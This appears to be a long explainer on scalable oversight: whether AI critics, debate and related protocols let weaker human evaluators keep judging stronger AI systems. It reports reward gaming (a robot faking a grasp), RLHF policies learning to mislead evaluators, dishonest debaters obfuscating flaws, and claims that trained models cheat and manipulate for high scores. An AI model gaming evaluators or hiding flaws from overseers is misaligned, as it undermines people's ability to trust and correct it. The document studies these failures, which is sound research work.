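# Does AI-assisted oversight keep up as the capability gap grows? The evidence that would show it scaling or stalling

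## How AI-assisted evaluation works, and what scaling and stalling would look like

In AI-assisted oversight, AI systems help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. An assistant may point out flaws in an answer, argue the opposing case or check the facts the answer depends on, and a person then decides whether to accept it. Researchers mostly study this as part of scalable oversight, the search for ways a weaker judge can reliably supervise a stronger system. It matters because developers train AI systems partly on human judgments of their outputs, and those judgments become unreliable once the outputs are too hard for people to assess.

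The policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by reward), is the AI system whose outputs the evaluator judges. The evaluator is the person, or sometimes the weaker model, that accepts, rejects or scores an output. The capability gap is how much better the policy is at the task than the unaided evaluator. AI systems improve from one generation to the next much faster than people do, so the gap widens. Whether assistance can make up the difference is an empirical question, and several results that seem to show it can are equally compatible with it falling short.

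### How human judgments train a policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out the method for deep neural networks, using video games and simulated robots. A person watches two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to assign scores that account for these choices. If the scores over the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the reward model predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with probability

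e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

so equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Meanwhile the policy learns to behave in whatever way earns the highest score. Because the reward model answers most of the time in the person's place, the scheme is cheap: people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the policy's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Developers of chatbots apply the same scheme to written answers and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback.

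The procedure rewards approval, which is only a stand-in for quality. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes an early case in which a robot earned approval without doing its task. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues.

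Careless mistakes by evaluators do much less damage than shared blind spots. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, and over many comparisons these mistakes largely cancel out. Evaluators who share a blind spot all err in the same direction, so the reward model learns to reward the flaw they miss.

Evaluators of chatbots have such blind spots. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) took answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first evaluator had rated "flawless" and ran a critic, an AI assistant trained to point out flaws, on them. Wherever the critic raised a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique at hand. In 24 per cent of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating.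 When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, the ratings were similarly low only 6 per cent of the time. The 24 per cent figure covers only answers the critic had flagged, so it doesn't estimate the share of flawed answers among all those rated "flawless".

### What a critic adds

In one example from the same study, the task was to write a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's function found the file's absolute path and used Python's startswith method to check whether it began with the name of the safe directory.

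An evaluator tests the function on two paths. It correctly returns the file at "/safedir/report.txt" and refuses access to "/home/anna/letters.txt". But it would also return the file at "/safedir_private/keys.txt", because that path begins with "/safedir" too. The evaluator doesn't test that path. Because the code is short, reads well and passes both tests, the evaluator approves it, and training makes the policy a little more likely to write such checks again.

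The critic's comment quoted the check and said that a directory with a similar name or a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another file) could bypass it, making it insecure. It suggested using a different command, commonpath, or a more robust method. With this comment, the evaluator needs one more test run to see the flaw. The evaluator also has to judge the critic's advice, because commonpath handles similar directory names but does not by itself follow links.

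McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a review form that a critic model had already filled in. The contractors commonly kept or deleted its comments, and less often reworded them or added their own. The critic was trained on human feedback. To provide it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described the bugs, and then ranked critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good critique should mention.

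In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed repeating this step, a method they called recursive reward modelling. People first train an agent on tasks they can judge alone. That agent helps them judge the work of a more capable agent, which helps them judge the next, and so on. To train a system that writes novels, for instance, people would first train assistants to summarise a plot, check grammar or trace a character's development, since these tasks are simpler than writing the book.

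The scheme assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, apply this premise to assistance, assuming that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. The "/safedir" program fits this well, because finding the flaw requires thinking of the look-alike name, but a person given the name can verify the flaw by typing it in.

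Other tasks fit the premise less well. Leike and colleagues concede that a bare yes or no gives an evaluator nothing to inspect, though they think the premise holds again once the evaluator also asks for an explanation. In a harder case from Saunders and colleagues, asking how to solve climate change leads to complex economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about climate change, so breaking up the problem may not produce anything easier to check. It is also unsettled whether errors accumulate along the chain. Leike and colleagues left open whether a small mistake in one agent's help could cause a larger one in the training of its successor.

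### Scaling and stalling as two curves

Suppose an experimenter knows which outputs are flawed and measures two quantities for each generation of the policy. Unaided accuracy is the share of outputs that evaluators judge correctly on their own, and assisted accuracy is the share they judge correctly with AI help. The experimenter can plot both against the capability gap. The unaided curve slopes down. If half the outputs are flawed, it approaches 50 per cent, the accuracy of guessing, and it could fall lower if the policy has learned to make bad work look better than good work.

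Assistance scales if the assisted curve stays level or nearly level as the gap grows. It stalls if the assisted curve also slopes down, even if it stays above the unaided curve. The vertical distance between the curves is the assistance benefit.

The figures below are invented. The same evaluators review three generations of a policy, half the outputs are flawed each time, and the critic comes from the same generation as the policy.

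| Policy generation | Unaided accuracy | Assisted accuracy if help scales | Benefit | Assisted accuracy if help stalls | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 90% | 10 points |
| Second | 65% | 89% | 24 points | 78% | 13 points |
| Third | 55% | 88% | 33 points | 70% | 15 points |

The benefit grows in both worlds because assisted accuracy falls more slowly than unaided accuracy, and this can happen even when assisted accuracy is poor. A study that reported only the benefits in the last column would describe help that becomes more valuable with every generation, while omitting that the assisted evaluators' error rate had tripled from 10 to 30 per cent.

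The benefit is more informative as a share of the errors that unaided evaluators make. Where help scales, the critic removes 50, then 69, then 73 per cent of those errors, and where it stalls, 50, then 37, then 33 per cent. Removing exactly half of the errors each time would also be stalling, because assisted accuracy would fall from 90 to 82.5 and then 77.5 per cent. To hold accuracy at 90 per cent, the critic would have to remove a growing share of the errors, 71 per cent in the second generation and 78 per cent in the third.

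Three generations are also a short series. A curve that loses two points over the measured range could drop sharply just beyond it, so the evidence for scaling is limited by the range of capability gaps tested.

### How accuracy can mislead

The table fixes the share of flawed outputs at one half. Outside an experiment, that share falls as the policy gets better at the same tasks. Suppose a policy is right 60 per cent of the time in its first generation, 80 per cent in its second and 95 per cent in its third. An evaluator who approves everything unread will appear to improve, with accuracy of 60, 80 and 95 per cent, while their false acceptance rate (the share of flawed outputs they approve) stays at 100 per cent.

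In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 participants questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants could consult a language model that they knew was correct most of the time. Its initial answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Participants were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 71 per cent after talking with the model, but copying the model's initial answers would have scored 75 per cent. Some participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. This produced no significant gain in overall accuracy, but an exploratory analysis found that those participants did better on the quarter of questions that the model initially got wrong, which are the ones that matter for oversight.

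False acceptances matter less when the policy is rarely wrong, but a fall in their number doesn't show that evaluators are catching more errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that more capable systems may make fewer errors, which reduces the need for oversight, but that people may find the remaining errors harder to notice. It proposes that AI companies track the share of AI-generated work that turns out to have defects, broken down by how much oversight the work received. This record is useful, but it mixes the two effects. If 40 per cent of outputs are flawed and evaluators approve a fifth of the flawed ones, 8 outputs in 100 are approved mistakes. If 5 per cent are flawed and evaluators approve four fifths of those, the figure is 4 in 100. A company that ships code is better off in the second case, but only because the policy makes fewer errors,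 since its reviewers are much worse at catching them.

This weakness becomes harmful when the reviewers' approval is also the training signal. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* finds that training a policy on an imperfect reward raised human approval and false acceptance much more than training on the true reward did. A low error rate today gives little assurance about a policy that keeps training against evaluators who miss most of its errors.

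In the same experiments, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training on the true reward made the policy correct more often, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. Evidently, either approval or correctness can rise without a matching rise in the other.

A poor critic can also lower false acceptance by raising alarms about everything. For example, an unaided evaluator might approve 90 of 100 sound programs and 40 of 100 flawed ones. With an alarmist critic, the same evaluator might approve 60 of the sound programs and 20 of the flawed ones. False acceptance has halved, but the evaluator now rejects a third of the sound programs it used to approve, and overall accuracy has fallen from 75 to 70 per cent. The evaluator could have cut false acceptance without a critic by being stricter.

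Real critics do raise false alarms. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that make more claims are more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include trivial complaints and nonexistent bugs. They could adjust this tradeoff by changing the length of the critiques, but did not know which balance would be best for training. Contractors working with the critic produced fewer spurious complaints than the critic alone, so people do some of the filtering. This result does not show how well they could filter complaints about code they don't understand.

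Easy tasks cause a different problem because they leave little room for improvement. If evaluators already judge 95 of 100 outputs correctly, even a perfect critic can add only five percentage points, so a small benefit doesn't show that assistance is failing. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports experiments in which human raters got better at their task and assistance no longer helped. That isn't stalling in the sense that matters here, because the raters needed less help.

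Success on an easy task is also hard to interpret. Evaluators in the study by Saunders and colleagues took up to about ten minutes to check each summary, and OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that summarisation is not difficult for people. A critic may help there mainly by pointing out flaws the evaluator would have understood at once. That is little evidence about flaws the evaluator cannot understand even after someone has pointed them out. Room for improvement also distorts comparisons between generations. In the invented table it grows from 20 points to 45 as unaided accuracy falls, so part of any growth in the benefit comes from the extra room.

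### Trends that tell the two outcomes apart

The most telling measurement is the false acceptance rate at a fixed rate of accepting sound outputs, tracked across several generations of the policy. Evaluators rate how confident they are that each output is sound, instead of giving a plain yes or no. For each generation, the experimenter sets the pass mark so that, say, 90 per cent of the sound outputs pass, then measures what share of the flawed ones also pass. Evaluators can't score well by approving or rejecting everything, and the proportion of flawed outputs in the sample doesn't directly affect the result.

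In the invented figures, evaluators always accept 90 per cent of sound work. Unaided evaluators approve 30 per cent of flawed outputs in the first generation, 60 per cent in the second and 80 per cent in the third. Assisted evaluators approve 10, 12 and 14 per cent if the help scales, and 10, 34 and 50 per cent if it stalls.

This rate can rise even if evaluators have not become worse at spotting any particular kind of flaw. A better policy may stop making obvious mistakes and leave only subtle ones, so evaluators could catch a smaller share of its flaws. Their approval would still be less reliable for anyone who depends on it. An experimenter can tell a change in the mix of flaws from a decline in the evaluators' skill by also including a fixed set of flaws of known difficulty in every round.

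Comparing how fast critique and generation improve is also informative. The policy and its critic often come from the same underlying model, and each new model tends to produce work whose flaws are harder to see while also being better at seeing flaws. An evaluator can keep getting usable warnings if critique keeps up with generation, but more and more flaws will reach the evaluator without a warning if it lags. Saunders and colleagues devised a way to measure this, the generator-discriminator-critique gaps, which compare how well one model produces answers, tells good answers from bad ones, and states what is wrong with the bad ones.

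This comparison can reveal problems before anyone runs a large trial with people, but it cannot replace the trial, because a valid critique may fail to convince people and a misleading critique of good work may look just like a sound critique of bad work. If critique kept pace with generation but assisted false acceptance still rose, the likely bottleneck would be evaluators who could not follow or did not trust the warnings they got. If critique fell behind, training evaluators better would do little, because they would not be getting the warnings they needed.

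## What supporters and sceptics predicted

Before anyone could measure whether AI help keeps pace, researchers argued about whether it would. They rarely mentioned a capability gap or a false acceptance rate, but most of their arguments imply something about both, so experiments could test them. The researchers don't divide neatly into supporters and sceptics. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback, co-wrote both the paper that proposed debate and, two years later, the main objection to it.

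### Debate and the quality of the judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for their answers and a judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) presents this as the limit of a progression through tasks that are increasingly hard for people to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. They can't demonstrate a robot's backflip, but they can recognise one. Other answers are harder still to judge because they have flaws a person would miss unless somebody pointed them out. A claimed flaw can also be mistaken, so somebody else must be able to rebut it, and debate allows for many such replies.

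In their example, a judge asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one debater has no reply that could change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the single line of argument that two strong opponents chose to argue about, not every consideration.

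The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, training should push both debaters towards the truth. Irving and his co-authors hypothesised that the best possible play would yield honest information far beyond the judge's own abilities.

They supported this with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let the judge be a fast program H that answers yes or no to a question q. If one AI system supplies a piece of evidence x, the judge can settle any question of the form "is there an x for which H(q, x) says yes?" If an opponent may reply with y, the question becomes

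∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

or "is there an x that survives every possible reply y?" Each further turn adds another layer. With enough turns, debate covers every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how this works. Alice states how many primes are below a trillion and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about 40 splits, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

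The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never errs in applying H. People are less reliable judges because they tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, and they may not understand the terms of a technical dispute. Irving and colleagues inferred that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit the result, but they left open whether people are above it. This can be tested by making both debaters stronger. Accuracy should hold up if the judge is above the threshold, but otherwise the debaters might only get better at lying.

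In their first experiment, the debaters had more information than the judge, but not better reasoning. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. Given six random pixels, the classifier identified 59.4 per cent of digits. In debates with six pixels, the honest program won 88.9 per cent of the time, even though the dishonest program could try all nine false labels and needed only one to succeed. When the dishonest program did not have to commit to a label in advance, the honest program won 74.4 per cent of the time. Successful lies clustered on a few digits, such as passing off a 4 as a 9, so the dishonest program was exploiting particular weaknesses in the judge. The experiment did not vary the debaters' strength, so it can't show how the results change as debaters get stronger.

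### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Jan Leike was lead author of the 2018 paper on recursive reward modelling, which rests on the premise that evaluating work is easier than producing it. He defended this premise in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) with examples from many domains. Spectators can tell who is ahead in a game they play badly, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. His most relevant example is academic research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet review committees agree on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject.

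Agreement between committees is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would make the same decision on 62.5 per cent of them. Committees can also share blind spots. Human authors also don't go through thousands of rounds of training on what one committee accepts.

Leike acknowledged that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. For example, a malicious system could plant a hidden weakness in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. Rewriting code that might be dangerous to run could be easier than finding the flaw in it. Leike also expected models to learn to fool human evaluators eventually.

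Leike expected recursive reward modelling to scale far enough to supervise AI systems that do alignment research, but not indefinitely. Those systems could then work on the harder problem. He reported a common objection from researchers at or close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that good alignment research requires creative planning towards goals, and that a system capable of it would also be dangerous. He replied that much weaker systems can help, such as a theorem prover whose proofs a simple program can check.

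Part of his optimism came from the study of critiques he co-wrote with Saunders and colleagues. Christiano considered AI help in noticing subtle problems a critical step in the most realistic plans for aligning powerful systems, but he found the study promising and not yet convincing. He thought the clearest test would be whether critiques made people faster and more accurate at judging ordinary summaries, as scored by others who had read the text carefully.

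Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were generally better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise, but they saw no strong reason to consider this trend fundamental. They also found no clear sign that models' ability to state flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them. Leike thought the gap between the two abilities was surprisingly small, but worried that it did not shrink as models got larger.

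By January 2026, Leike was at Anthropic and more optimistic about training current models. But in *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) still described this as alignment "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what the models produced. For much of 2025, his team's scalable oversight work had focused on hard tasks without clear criteria for success, and it had made little progress. The team didn't know why, but their best guess was that the tasks with reliable labels did not benefit from reasoning. That makes the result weak evidence of stalling, but here a supporter was reporting that AI assistance had not yet worked where people would need it most.

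In the essay, Leike also narrows the forecast, now aiming for an AI system about as good at alignment research as its overseers, who would understand its work because it is in their own field. The capability gap would then be close to zero, so supervising the system successfully would provide little evidence about whether assistance keeps working as the gap grows.

He also expects to need less human judgment, because researchers can already measure progress on several alignment problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some support. Its AI agents developed training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, and the best beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But benchmarks scored the results, so the study did not test whether people could have judged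 them.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Irving and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks without such a benchmark. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, it argues that an automated researcher can be dangerous on these tasks because flawed human judgment lets its errors pass undetected. Co-author Geoffrey Irving led the original work on debate.

### Flaws that neither side can find

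In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges. They countered several tricks, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, by changing the rules, but had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is at fault.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. The judge asks whether it has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a test that shows it does, without finding them, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it, which together would mean that there are no prime factors.

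The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which, because anyone who could reliably tell would be able to factor the number. So the honest debater has to guess, and the dishonest debater splits the chosen range again. After ten splits there are 1,024 pieces. If only one of them contains a false claim, the honest debater has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it, and otherwise the judge checks a true claim.

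The dishonest debater can likewise complain that the honest proof contains a mistake somewhere. Either way, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who trusts it and another who suspects a flaw but can't locate it. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, since the honest debater might persuade the judge that mistakes in a proof are much easier to find than factors. But they could build arguments that seemed indistinguishable from honest ones for every physics question they were studying.

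In their recipe, the dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the overall answer is right, and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The claim must sound like something an honest debater would say, and it must support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then defends that claim with another one chosen the same way, and so on. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible false claims to support the false answer.

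Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Two of their honest examples already had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single step to favour the honest side. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent steps, it is 74 per cent likely when each step is 99 per cent likely to be true, but 29 per cent likely when each is 96 per cent likely. A judge who can't detect that three-point difference won't know whether to believe the conclusion.

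Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish only arguments that are short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to hold despite a few. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument behind them. Experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident in a claim without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. So debate could stall even when both debaters know the right answer. As the policy's concepts move further from the judge's, the judge needs a longer argument, and extra ability doesn't help the honest debater unless it helps to find the flaw.

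Leike replied in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that an assistant can point out missing evidence, and people can then reject the work. If a policy writes code that relies on a guess that some number is prime, they reject the code whether or not the guess is right. People then accept less flawed work, but they also reject some sound work. Leike acknowledged that this drawback could be substantial.

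### A debate that doesn't require finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar kind of rejection into the rules. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, gives each a probability of being true and does not have to identify a false one. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches a question that a person can judge. If neither debater can find a flaw, Bob wins.

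In the example of RSA-2048, Bob could give each of the dishonest debater's two claims a probability of 50 per cent. To gain from this, Alice would have to know which claim deserves a higher probability, which she can't work out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any given Alice, there is a Bob who uses little more computation than she does and whose probabilities she can't distinguish from the truth. An honest Bob can therefore win on average against a dishonest Alice, however well she has hidden the flaw.

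But Bob can use the same method against a sound argument. In the 30-step example, he might say 96 per cent for every step when the right figure is 99. This makes the conclusion look improbable, and Alice may be unable to show that any one of his numbers is too low. The protocol's guarantee that an honest Alice can win holds only if she can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. A large set of software tests might qualify, because together they can show that a program works even if Bob doubts each one.

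An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities (how likely one claim is given that others are true), which led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected version of July 2026 defines it by limiting changes in the probability of each claim taken separately.

Alice needs a stable argument to win approval for sound work, but Bob does not need one to defeat flawed work. When only unstable arguments are available, the protocol can't separate true ones from false ones, so it rejects both. The test described earlier compares false acceptance while holding the acceptance of sound outputs at 90 per cent, so the protocol could pass only if the policy could find a stable argument for at least nine in ten sound outputs. The theorem does not show how many sound outputs have such an argument, or whether the share falls as tasks get harder. It also does not show that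 ordinary training would produce a Bob good enough for his role.

### Doubts about trained systems

More recently, in lectures presented in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes.

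If he is right, assistance could fail even if the capability gap does not grow. Further training against the same evaluator might be enough, because the policy could learn which flaws get past both the person and the critic. An experiment that compares successive generations of a policy therefore has to separate the effects of greater ability from those of stronger optimisation pressure (how hard training has pushed the policy to win approval).

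### What each position predicts

Supporters and sceptics rarely said which result would change their minds. In the table, "inferred" marks predictions and tests that follow from their arguments but go beyond what they wrote.

| Claim | Who holds it | What it predicts | Result that should move its holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is harder than refuting a lie | Irving and colleagues | Honest debaters beat liars, and accuracy holds as both debaters get stronger (second part inferred) | Liars win more often as both debaters improve, even before capable, practised judges (inferred) |
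| Evaluation is easier than generation, far enough to supervise alignment research | Leike, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, and *Alignment is not solved* | People can evaluate research by systems about as able as themselves | Research reviewers agree no better than chance, or assisted experts miss most planted flaws (second part inferred) |
| AI help in noticing subtle problems is critical to realistic alignment plans | Christiano, in 2022 | Critiques make people faster and more accurate at judging ordinary outputs (inferred) | A large trial finds no gain in speed or accuracy (inferred) |
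| Favourable trends in critique may not be fundamental | Saunders and colleagues | The trend could fail on other tasks or with larger models (inferred) | Critique catches up with the detection of flaws across many tasks and model sizes (inferred) |
| Dishonest debaters can hide flaws in long arguments | Barnes and Christiano | Debate fails on some questions that both debaters can answer | Honest debaters reliably locate flaws in long arguments built to hide them |
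| An estimator can defeat a flawed argument without locating the flaw | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | False acceptance stays low, but the protocol rejects sound answers that lack a stable argument | Trained provers win with false claims against estimators of similar strength, or few sound answers have stable arguments (inferred) |
| Human judgment lets an automated researcher's errors pass on tasks that are hard to supervise | Bowkis and colleagues | Reviewers miss more errors where no objective benchmark exists (inferred) | Assisted reviewers catch planted errors equally well with and without a benchmark (inferred) |
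| Training for high scores encourages cheating and manipulation | Christiano, in the lectures presented by Christiano and Wiblin | More training against an assisted evaluator raises false acceptance (inferred) | False acceptance stays low under prolonged training, as measured against ground truth withheld from the evaluator (inferred) |

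## Whether a model can criticise what it can produce

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues measured both the favourable trend in self-critique and the gap between detecting flaws and stating them. They used GPT-3-style models, so their results are weak evidence of how well current systems write critiques, but researchers could apply the same method to newer models.

### Larger models became better self-critics

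Saunders and colleagues trained five models of different capability to imitate people at several tasks, including writing summaries, deciding whether a summary had any flaw, and writing a critique. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary of a story about "king Steve" places it in a medieval kingdom, and a valid critique points out that the setting is a video game. Because each model learned all these tasks, they expected any information it had about a mistake when writing a summary to be available to it when writing a critique.

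Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. Labellers (the contractors who judged the outputs) found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15 per cent of the worst models' summaries, but in over 30 per cent of the best models'. Even among the summaries that labellers did fault, those from larger models were harder for models to critique helpfully. Larger models nevertheless wrote helpful critiques for a larger share of their own summaries, both overall and among those that labellers had faulted.

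Assistance needs this kind of trend in order to scale, but a critique could count as "helpful" for pointing out a minor error. For one summary, about Mike Pompeo's views on human rights, the largest model wrote eight critiques. The five left after removing duplicates all pointed out that "principles" was misspelled as "principals", and a labeller marked three of them as helpful. For a summary about coronavirus measures in Los Angeles, the same model pointed out that the article didn't support a claim about how the city was using a Navy hospital ship. A count of helpful critiques includes both kinds. The best model's critiques were also much less helpful than human-written ones.

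Large models could use their critiques to improve their summaries, while small models gained little or nothing. But large models could also improve a summary without a critique. Rewriting with a critique worked better than rewriting without one only when the model generated several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful, so a typical self-critique added little.

### Three scores on one scale

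These results compare critique with generation. They don't show whether a model's critiques mention all the flaws it can detect. To find out, Saunders and colleagues expressed three abilities as the quality of the answers that each one yields:

- The generator's score, G, is the average quality of a single answer.
- For the discriminator's score, D, the model writes two answers to the same question and estimates the probability that each has a flaw. D is the average quality of the answers with the lower estimate.
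- For the critique score, C, the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person rates how severe the critiques are, counting invalid ones as least severe. C is the average quality of the answers with the milder critique.

The gaps are the differences between these scores:

GD gap = D − G

GC gap = C − G

CD gap = D − C

The GD gap measures how much a model's answers could improve if its own flaw detection were used to choose among them. The GC gap measures how much they could improve using the model's critiques, checked by a person. The CD gap is the first improvement minus the second, and it is positive when the model is better at detecting flaws than at stating them.

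Asking a model to choose between two answers to the same question also prevents it from scoring well just by recognising which questions are hard, which it could do if it graded answers one at a time.

One of their measures of quality is the win rate, or how often labellers prefer the chosen answer to an ordinary answer from the same model. G is then always 50 per cent, and a method that chooses from N answers can't exceed 1 − 1/(2N), which is 75 per cent for two. This limit applies when the comparison answer is drawn at random from the same N answers. With two answers, the chosen answer is compared with itself half the time, which counts as half a win. The rest of the time it is compared with the other answer, and a perfect choice always wins. The maximum win rate is therefore ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾.

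Suppose a small and a large model each answer 100 questions twice, and one answer in each pair is better than the other. If a method picks the better answer with probability p, its win rate is ¼ + p/2. The figures below are invented.

| Method of choosing | Small model: better answer chosen | Win rate | Large model: better answer chosen | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (G) | 50 of 100 | 50% | 50 of 100 | 50% |
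| By critique (C) | 66 of 100 | 58% | 78 of 100 | 64% |
| By flaw estimate (D) | 78 of 100 | 64% | 90 of 100 | 70% |

From the small model to the large one, the GD gap grows from 14 to 20 points and the GC gap from 8 to 14, while the CD gap stays at 6. The critiques improve, providing 70 per cent of the gain from the flaw estimates, up from 57 per cent. But choosing by critique still gives the worse answer in 12 more pairs than choosing by flaw estimate.

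The 75 per cent limit on the win rate can distort the trend. As two methods approach it, the gap between them must shrink, so a shrinking CD gap among very strong models could partly reflect the limit. The limit is even lower where answers are simply right or wrong, because choosing between two answers can't help when both are right or both are wrong. If a model is right half the time, a perfect discriminator reaches a win rate of only 62.5 per cent.

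### The gaps differed by task

Saunders and colleagues also used four synthetic tasks, for which a program could determine whether an answer or a critique was correct.

| Task | What a critique had to state | Better at choosing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | A flaw in the summary | Discrimination |
| 3-SAT: choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds | A clause of the formula that the answer fails to satisfy | Discrimination |
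| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critique |
| Sorting words alphabetically | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | Critique |
| RACE: multiple-choice questions about a passage | A question answered wrongly, and the right answer | Critique |

The GD and GC gaps were consistently positive, except where models couldn't do the task at all. For summaries, both may have grown slightly with model size, while the CD gap stayed about the same. On most synthetic tasks, the CD gap may have shrunk as models got larger, which would mean that critique ability was catching up with discrimination ability. RACE showed the opposite trend. Critiques there were close to perfect, and it was harder for models to know when an answer needed one.

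Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gaps depend on the task and that it was unclear whether the CD gap could be closed in general. They expected closing it to be harder for difficult, realistic tasks. There was no sign of the gap closing for summarising, which of the five tasks is the closest to the work AI systems do for people.

### What a persistent gap would mean

OpenAI interpreted the positive CD gap for summaries as evidence that models have information about some problems they "can't or don't articulate". The same model provides both the flaw estimate and the critique, so if its estimates identify the worse answer more often than its critiques do, it must have some information about the answers that the critiques leave out.

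That information need not be a specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might recognise a labeller's writing style and have learned that this labeller's answers tend to be faulty. It could then correctly rate the answer as poor without identifying a specific error. Similarly, people can tell a cat from a dog without being able to explain how. Such unstated knowledge is also a problem for oversight, because the evaluator needs something to check.

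Such omissions matter more in training, which is why Saunders and colleagues consider a negative GC gap undesirable. A model with such a gap could produce some good answers but not always explain why worse ones are worse, so training against its critiques would reward answers that only look good. They proposed improving critique until C is at least as high as G, and treated C = D as a more ambitious goal.

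Whether assistance scales depends more directly on the GC gap. If this gap stays positive as the policy improves, critiques can still separate the policy's better answers from its worse ones. If it shrinks towards zero well before the policy's answers become flawless, the evaluator is losing useful warnings, and assistance is likely to stall. A constant CD gap is compatible with either outcome. It shows that the critic could be more helpful, but an evaluator can do well without hearing about every flaw the model detects.

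Critiques can still be useful when the CD gap is positive, because the discriminator learns from human labels and can inherit the labellers' blind spots. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. A discriminator trained on labels for "this code has a security vulnerability" wouldn't learn to flag it. A critic might still point it out, because people could verify the vulnerability once they had read about it.

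### Problems with the measure

For summaries, the scores depend on labellers, and the same study's trial showed that unaided labellers miss flaws. Two labellers comparing the same answers agreed only about 75 per cent of the time. Labellers who miss the same flaws can also bias the scores. If the people who label the training data all overlook certain omissions, the discriminator will learn to overlook them too, and labellers with the same habit will count its choices as correct.

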